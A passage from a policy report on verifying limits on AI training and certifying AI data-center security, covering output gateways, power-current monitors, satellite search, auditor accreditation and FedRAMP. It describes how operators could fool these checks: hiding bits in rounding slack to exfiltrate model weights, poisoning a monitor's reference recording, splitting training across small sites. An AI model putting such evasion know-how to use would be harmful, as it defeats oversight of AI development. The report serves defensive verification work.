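5. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a secure verification facility, which repeats the computation and compares the fingerprints.

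If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Once enough records have passed these checks, the inspector can also add up how long the declared work should have taken and see whether the cluster had time for anything else.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The only measurement comes from a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to reach that speed, since other teams have built similar traffic filters that do.

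Their other results are calculations. For 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte package.

The calculated leak is more worrying. Because of rounding, the verification facility can't always reproduce an answer exactly and has to accept small deviations, which an operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. On a fully used cluster of 200,000 accelerators, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This rate is about 26 times the 193 kilobytes per second that would give defenders 60 days to stop a thief in the earlier example. Faked hardware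 failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Software that makes every computation exactly repeatable could close most of the larger leak, and some developers already use it.

Even a perfect gateway can show only that the results of hidden work did not leave through the monitored cables. A state could still train a forbidden model and use it inside the building, or carry it out on a drive. Inspectors would also need the physical checks described earlier and evidence of what the chips were doing.

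The fingerprints can reveal short answers, because an inspector could guess an answer, calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could find any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens into each package.

To certify the gateway, for example, a test team could take full control of a cluster and try to send a known file past the inspector. The gateway could pass if getting a terabyte through would take at least 60 days. Each state should use its own attackers, since neither has a reason to trust the other's failure to break in.

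### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

Measuring the electric current that chips draw inside a data center offers evidence of what they are doing without anyone reading the data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 accelerator and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. He then used these recordings to train software to raise an alarm whenever the current looked different, which required no examples of forbidden training.

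In one day of recordings, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among ordinary requests, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also tried five ways of disguising training, and for each one the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training.

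An ordinary classifier, which learns from examples of training, also detected all 188 episodes. But classifiers can fail against disguises they have not learned. Kimpson cites two other studies from 2026 in which classifiers identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but one of those classifiers caught only 43% of the training when the disguise was unfamiliar.

The weakness of Kimpson's method is that an operator might secretly train during the reference recording, which sets the alarm threshold. In one experiment, he added 18 windows of training to the recording's 340 windows of permitted work. The monitor then missed every window of a run in which training and requests shared the chip. It raised no alarm on permitted work and still recognised more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it worked.

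A standard would therefore have to let the inspector control what runs during the reference recording, and then require a test with disguised training. It would also need evidence from larger systems. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

The sensor shows only that the chip departed from its declared work, not what it was computing. Its recordings could still reveal commercial secrets, such as how busy a service is. Sensors for a whole site would be less intrusive and need fewer cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps, and reports that it catches most long training runs that are disguised within a day.

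### Finding undeclared sites

All these methods need access to the chips or the building. To find an undeclared site, inspectors can look for its cooling equipment, heat and power use.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 chips need about 10 megawatts and fit into 2,000 square metres. A building that small would stand out if it had cooling towers, because in the United States 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. One classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

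The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to exceed the proposed caps, assuming a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | What an observer might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
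| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

The choice of cap therefore matters as much as the quality of the satellites. A site with 1,000 chips would probably go unnoticed and could break the cap of 10^24 within a month, but it would be no threat to a cap of 10^27.

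These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that inspectors can't rule out even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state conceals it. Power records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a high, steady load. Accounts of who bought the chips set a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

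For small sites, people may be a better source of information than satellites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and secure channels for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

Observation from outside needs no permission if it uses satellites, but it reveals little about the work in a building. It can prove that a site exists but can't rule out others. A fair test would have analysts search a region that contains known data centers of different sizes, some disguised, among many similar buildings. The test report should state how many data centers of each size the analysts missed.

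### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. He considers six of the 20 to be the core of a treaty:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Partly deployable now |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development |
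| Proof of training, such as Shavit's scheme | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processors | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in hardware | Needs research and development |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. That is true of four of the six mechanisms, but inspection is an important exception. Requiring several governments to jointly approve each training run is even further away, and he rates it speculative.

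Mechanisms on the chip may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so if work began at once, they would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. He thinks the small group of companies that make advanced chips could lose its dominance between 2032 and 2036, after which it would be harder to insist on new hardware.

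The ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, and some may be too generous. He calls workload classification deployable in cooperative settings partly because of the 95% accuracy figure, which came from telling types of neural network apart. But his list omits a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed. A gateway needs no new AI chips, so it could be ready sooner than the on-chip mechanisms.

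### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Many of these proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA checks states' records of nuclear material against what its inspectors find, and also uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A chip registry with inspections would work similarly. Advanced chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by few producers.

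Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. The inspections of declared material had worked as intended, but the agency had little power to look elsewhere. In 1997 it introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

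If an AI treaty covered only declared clusters, every gateway and sensor could pass its tests while an undeclared cluster ran nearby. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already grants such a right for any facility in a member state, which cannot refuse the inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever used that right.

Chips and the AI models trained on them are harder to control than nuclear material in some ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. The nuclear comparison is encouraging in another respect. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can later find traces of tampering. A state's laboratory could probably alter a few chips easily, but altering thousands one by one would be very expensive.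 The greater danger is a hidden change at the factory that affects every chip.

### Objections and replies

A developer might avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little regular traffic to detect. At 40% utilisation, 100 containers with 100 chips each could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month if the distance between them did not slow the training.

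It does reduce speed somewhat, and nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the largest clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that a system that tracks every chip still works when the chips are far apart. Tracking suits new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, but it doesn't help with chips that have already disappeared.

More efficient algorithms are a harder problem because states would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, and each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find. Computing used after training can also make up for less training. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by using more computing on each answer. Ansari found no mechanism for monitoring a model in use that would be adequate against a highly capable state.

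Scher replies that a halt would also have to restrict research into better algorithms. He lists 28 ways to verify this, including interviews with researchers, AI systems that review code, and resident inspectors like those the US regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But he cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method can reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to confirm the best ones. A research ban would therefore probably slow progress but not stop it.

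States may also refuse to let foreigners inspect or disable their computers. Most countries import their advanced chips, so off-switches would give a few producers, above all the United States, power over everyone else's data centers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require the approval of a majority of governments. Nobody has worked out the details, such as what happens to a chip if a government doesn't answer in time.

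Finally, a government could use the same tools against its own citizens or against competitors of companies it favours. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors employees, and he accepts that some of the methods might prove undesirable. Better technical design can only partly reduce this risk. The gateway gives inspectors fingerprints instead of messages, but it can't stop a government from searching researchers' homes.

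The case for off-switches is weaker than the case for inspection. An attacker who stole the licensing keys, or a government that misused them, could stop hospitals' computers along with forbidden training. Shavit's logs, the gateway and the current sensor can all work without an off-switch. They would reveal a violation and leave the response to governments.

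## Who runs the tests and what a certificate proves

A government that acts on a reported violation and a developer who rents a cluster because it passed a test both have to trust whoever ran the test. The operator, a customer, an independent body or a government could each try to load altered firmware on the same 300 accelerators, but a passing result would be more believable from some of them than from others.

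### Operators, customers, independent bodies and governments

| Tester | Access | Skill | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Complete | Knows the equipment best | Low, since the staff are already there | Wants to pass |
| Customer | Whatever the contract allows | High at large developers, low at most others | Each customer pays for its own tests | Wants the truth, but may not want a delay |
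| Independent body | Whatever the operator or a law allows | Varies, hence accreditation | A fee, which the operator normally pays | Wants the operator to hire it again |
| Government | Can be broad, if a law provides for it | Specialists are scarce | Taxpayers or licence fees pay | May want trade secrets, or favour some companies |

The operator's own tests are the best way to find faults, because its staff can run them every night without giving outsiders access. Outsiders have less reason to believe the results, though. A customer wants results it can trust for the cluster that will hold its model, but a GPU cloud with 400 customers can't let all of them scan its management network. It can instead let one independent tester do so on behalf of them all.

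Government inspectors are few, but they can have legal powers that private testers lack. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use exported goods of all kinds. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Other industries involve governments more when a mistake could do more harm. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. If AI data centers followed this pattern, a government would take part directly in testing whether a foreign state could steal a leading model, and would leave the testing of pumps and chillers to engineering firms.

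The usual worry about private testers is that they are paid by the companies they test. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information* bars food exporters' own employees from auditing them, but doesn't treat payment by the exporter as a conflict of interest. That seems too relaxed if the company can also choose a more lenient auditor next year. A regulator can reduce the temptation to be lenient by repeating some audits itself. If it repeats a random 5%, there is a 64% chance that it will repeat at least one of 20 audits in which an auditor overlooked serious faults.

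### How accreditation works

The US government's FedRAMP program, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has a well-developed system for approving assessors. An assessment firm goes through these steps:

1. It spends at least a year in an inspection program run by A2LA, a private accreditation body. One of the program's requirements is ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies.
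2. It applies to FedRAMP for recognition. FedRAMP accepts no assessments from firms without it.
3. A2LA checks the firm every year and reassesses it fully at least every two years. The firm has 75 days to correct any faults.
4. The firm completes at least two FedRAMP assessments every two years, so that it stays in practice.

FedRAMP (2026) withdraws recognition as soon as A2LA reports that a firm's accreditation has lapsed, and a firm that loses recognition twice can't get it back. Firms must report foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours.

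A firm also can't assess a cloud service within two years of working as a consultant on it. But FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows assessors to give advice during an assessment if this is unlikely to compromise their objectivity. An assessor may therefore suggest a repair one year and have to judge it the next.

Grunewald's proposal would create something similar for exported chips. Importers would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise the auditor for not carrying it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, new specialist firms and even manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or exempt exports from the licence requirement if an approved auditor oversees them.

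Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a random chip had been diverted, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. Roughly $3,000 per inspection seems little for sending a specialist to a foreign data center, although Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound. Even at ten times the cost, the audits would come to only 0.05% of the chips' price.

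Grunewald estimates, very uncertainly, that BIS would need 3 people for 2 to 5 months to start the scheme and 6 to 14 people to run it. He argues that BIS already has relevant experience from its Validated End-User program, which involves vetting companies, analysing their regular reports, coordinating site visits and withdrawing authorisations.

A scheme for whole AI data centers would need more preparation, because somebody has to write the test methods before anyone can accredit a firm to use them. ISO/IEC 17020 describes how a competent inspection body works, but not how to check whether a liquid-cooled rack survives a pump failure. Few firms would have all the skills needed, so the scheme could accredit some for power and cooling and others for firmware and attestation. The accreditation body could test an applicant's skill directly by planting 20 faults in a spare cluster and counting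 how many the applicant finds.

Assessment firms would also need enough work. If the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's database each had one assessment a year, there would be 26 assessments in two years. Under FedRAMP's minimum of two per firm, that is enough for at most 13 firms, and fewer if several firms share the work at each site.

### Yearly audits and continuous evidence

Guo and Tomlinson argue in NIST's draft that audits at a single point in time suit AI poorly, because models learn continuously, developers update them often, and the data is spread across many storage systems. They want automatic, real-time logs wherever the system handles data, so that operators can trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights.

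The argument is convincing for settings that change quickly. Suppose an administrator accidentally opens a path from rented servers to the server controllers, and someone closes it ten days later. A one-day audit on a random day of the year has about a 3% chance of falling within those ten days. A nightly automatic test would find the path within a day. Operators also usually know when the auditor is coming, so they can fix problems beforehand.

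But the reasons Guo and Tomlinson give concern data and models more than infrastructure. Doors, generators and shielding change slowly, so a yearly test suits them fairly well. Continuous evidence also normally comes from the operator's own systems, and a dishonest operator can falsify a log every day. Some of the most informative tests, such as a red team exercise or a power cut, can't run continuously.

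Combining automatic checks with outside testing is better than relying on either alone. Automatic checks suit firmware versions, attestation, user accounts and network connections. An outside tester should visit periodically to confirm that these checks work. For example, the tester could connect an unauthorised machine to the management network and see whether the operator's monitoring raises an alarm.

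FedRAMP has moved in this direction with 20x, a certification path it has offered since July 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes 20x as based on more measurable and reusable evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that providers must also submit a quarterly report listing changes to the service, vulnerabilities they have decided to accept, and incidents or a statement that there were none. Quarterly reports are still far from real time, so a customer could be relying on three-month-old information.

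Outside assessors still carry out a yearly assessment. They have to check both that a security measure exists and that it works, and FedRAMP tells them not to simply review documents or screenshots. If a provider says that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor must confirm that the rule is in place and that the traffic is blocked.

The older path, Rev5, uses the controls in SP 800-53. Providers in its two highest classes must include firmware integrity and red team exercises in the assessment every year, but they may include other controls only once every three years. This year's certificate can therefore depend partly on a test from two years ago. That may be acceptable for an office system, but a GPU cloud could have replaced many of its accelerators since then.

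### Which changes should trigger a retest

A fixed schedule can't anticipate every change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts significant changes by their effect on the service:

- Routine changes, such as ordinary patches or extra capacity, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as a complicated software update, need a notice within 10 business days after completion.
- Transformative changes, such as a move to another data center or a new management system, need notices 30 and 10 business days beforehand, and again after completion and after testing.
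- A change to another certification class needs a new assessment.

These categories are a useful start for AI clusters, but the notice periods don't always match the risk. The table applies the categories to some likely changes and gives illustrative retests.

| Change | Notice under FedRAMP's rules | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Routine firmware patch | None | Attestation on every updated chip, and attempts to load old and altered firmware on a sample |
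| Firmware that changes how the chip protects its memory | Probably afterwards | The search for readable weights, before any real weights return |
| New tenant on shared hardware | Probably none | Memory clearing, and connections between customers |
| New generation of accelerators | Depends on how the provider classifies it | Acceptance tests, coolant flow, power swings and attestation |
| Move to another building | Beforehand and afterwards | The building, and every security test that relied on the old one |

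For a developer with valuable weights, notice 10 business days after a firmware change is too late. A thief who exploited a mistake in the new firmware could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds over a fast link. The contract should require advance notice so that the developer can remove the weights until the new firmware passes its tests. The provider can't delay emergency repairs for this, but it can at least tell the developer immediately.

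The provider also decides which category a change belongs to. It must keep records of these decisions and show them to FedRAMP on request. A tester can compare the records with the attested firmware versions to find updates the provider never classified.

### How to read a certificate

Suppose the GPU cloud shows the developer a certificate stating that its cluster of 20,000 accelerators "meets SL3 requirements". It is now October 2026, and the developer asks for the full report (the case is illustrative):

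- Scope: the tester checked 80 of RAND's 262 controls, in the computing and management zones. The report doesn't cover storage.
- Period: the tests took place from 2 to 13 February 2026.
- Sample: the tester tried to load altered firmware on 60 accelerators chosen at random, and all 60 refused it. The tester also tried to reach all 5,000 server controllers from a rented server in every rack, and every attempt failed.
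- Exceptions: 2 of 40 cancelled administrator accounts still worked a day later. The GPU cloud says it has solved the problem, but nobody has tested this.
- Excluded suppliers: the landlord and the company that maintains the cooling system.
- Payment: the GPU cloud paid the tester, who had also helped write its security plan in 2025.

The GPU cloud also mentions that it replaced 4,000 accelerators in June. The developer can now check which claims the report supports.

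| Claim | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|
| In February, rented servers could not reach the controllers | Yes, because the tester tried every controller from every rack |
| In February, most accelerators refused altered firmware | Yes, but nearly 1,000 could still have accepted it |
| Today's accelerators refuse altered firmware | Not for the 4,000 that arrived in June |
| Former administrators lose their access within a day | No, the test found the opposite |
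| The weights are safe from criminal groups and insiders | No, since 182 controls, the storage and the landlord's staff are outside the scope |

The "nearly 1,000" figure comes from the sample size. If 980 of the 20,000 accelerators (4.9%) accepted altered firmware, a random sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. This calculation assumes random selection, so it would not apply if the GPU cloud had chosen the 60 accelerators itself.

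The tester's earlier work on the security plan is another reason for caution. FedRAMP's two-year rule would have disqualified this firm. The results may still be correct, but the developer should ask for the raw logs of the connection test and repeat a few of the attempts.

Rather than start again, the developer could ask for attestation from all 20,000 accelerators, a firmware test on 300 of the new ones and another test of cancelled accounts. Storage needs its own full test because it holds the checkpoints. It would also help if providers published basic facts such as the name of the current assessor and the date of the next report, which FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) say should generally be public.

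### DigiNotar, a certified company that an intruder had taken over

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued website certificates, the digital credentials that let a browser recognise a genuine website. Outside auditors had certified it against a European standard for such companies. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used the false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran.

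DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't tell the public. A Gmail user in Iran exposed it in late August, after Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google used, so it detected the false certificate even though DigiNotar had signed it.

The security firm Fox-IT then examined DigiNotar's systems and found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it investigated, and a single weak password that gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. A tester trying to break in would have had a good chance of finding these faults. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

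The audit had not prevented any of this. A comparison with information that DigiNotar didn't control exposed the problem. A developer can make similar comparisons for an AI cluster, such as checking attested chip identities against the manufacturer's list or the operator's job logs against the electricity company's meter readings.

### What could make tests binding or usual

Government purchasing is probably the quickest route. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, FedRAMP's new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with some later deadlines. They cover infrastructure, including physical access and firmware, but apply to cloud services in general, not specifically to AI clusters. They bind only providers that want federal customers, so a GPU cloud that rents only to private developers can ignore them unless its customers ask for the same evidence.

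BIS could make independent audits a condition of licences to export chips to data centers abroad, as Grunewald proposes. The audits would cover the chips and their location. They would not cover data centers in the United States, which don't need an export licence for chips that stay in the country.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure both the models and their physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its cluster therefore has to pass the requirements on to the GPU cloud by contract. The Act does not prescribe any particular test of a data center. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes into more detail on protecting model weights but does not set power or cooling tests either.

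Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI assessors but set no requirements for data centers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Such a register could still be useful for infrastructure if the state later extended it to firms that test clusters.

The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It could make outside audits more common, but a company that abandoned them would not be breaking the law.

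### Voluntary or mandatory

The best argument for voluntary standards is that many of the tests are new. Nobody knows yet which firmware tests find the most serious faults, or how small a limit on outgoing data is practical. A law that fixed the pass marks now could force companies to spend money on the wrong protection for years. FedRAMP spent a year trying out its 20x approach with agencies, cloud providers and assessors before opening it widely. A mandatory scheme would also start with very few qualified assessors, and companies that only want a certificate would look for the most lenient ones.

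A company that skips expensive tests can charge less than one that runs them, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for testing. Much of the harm also falls on people who have no contract with the operator. The sudden loss of demand in Northern Virginia, for example, disturbed the whole eastern grid. If a criminal group stole a dangerous model, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

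Whether the law should require a test can depend on the risk it covers. A buyer who accepts slow storage bears most of the loss, so a contract is enough. Voltage dips can harm everyone on the grid, and Texas has shown that a regulator can write measurable limits for them, so a mandatory test makes sense. The theft of model weights could also harm outsiders, but the available tests can't establish that a site is safe from a capable government. For that risk, a law could require developers to commission an independent test and give the regulator the full report, including its scope and exceptions, without setting a pass mark yet. The regulator should keep the details confidential, because a list of a data center's untested defences would help a thief.
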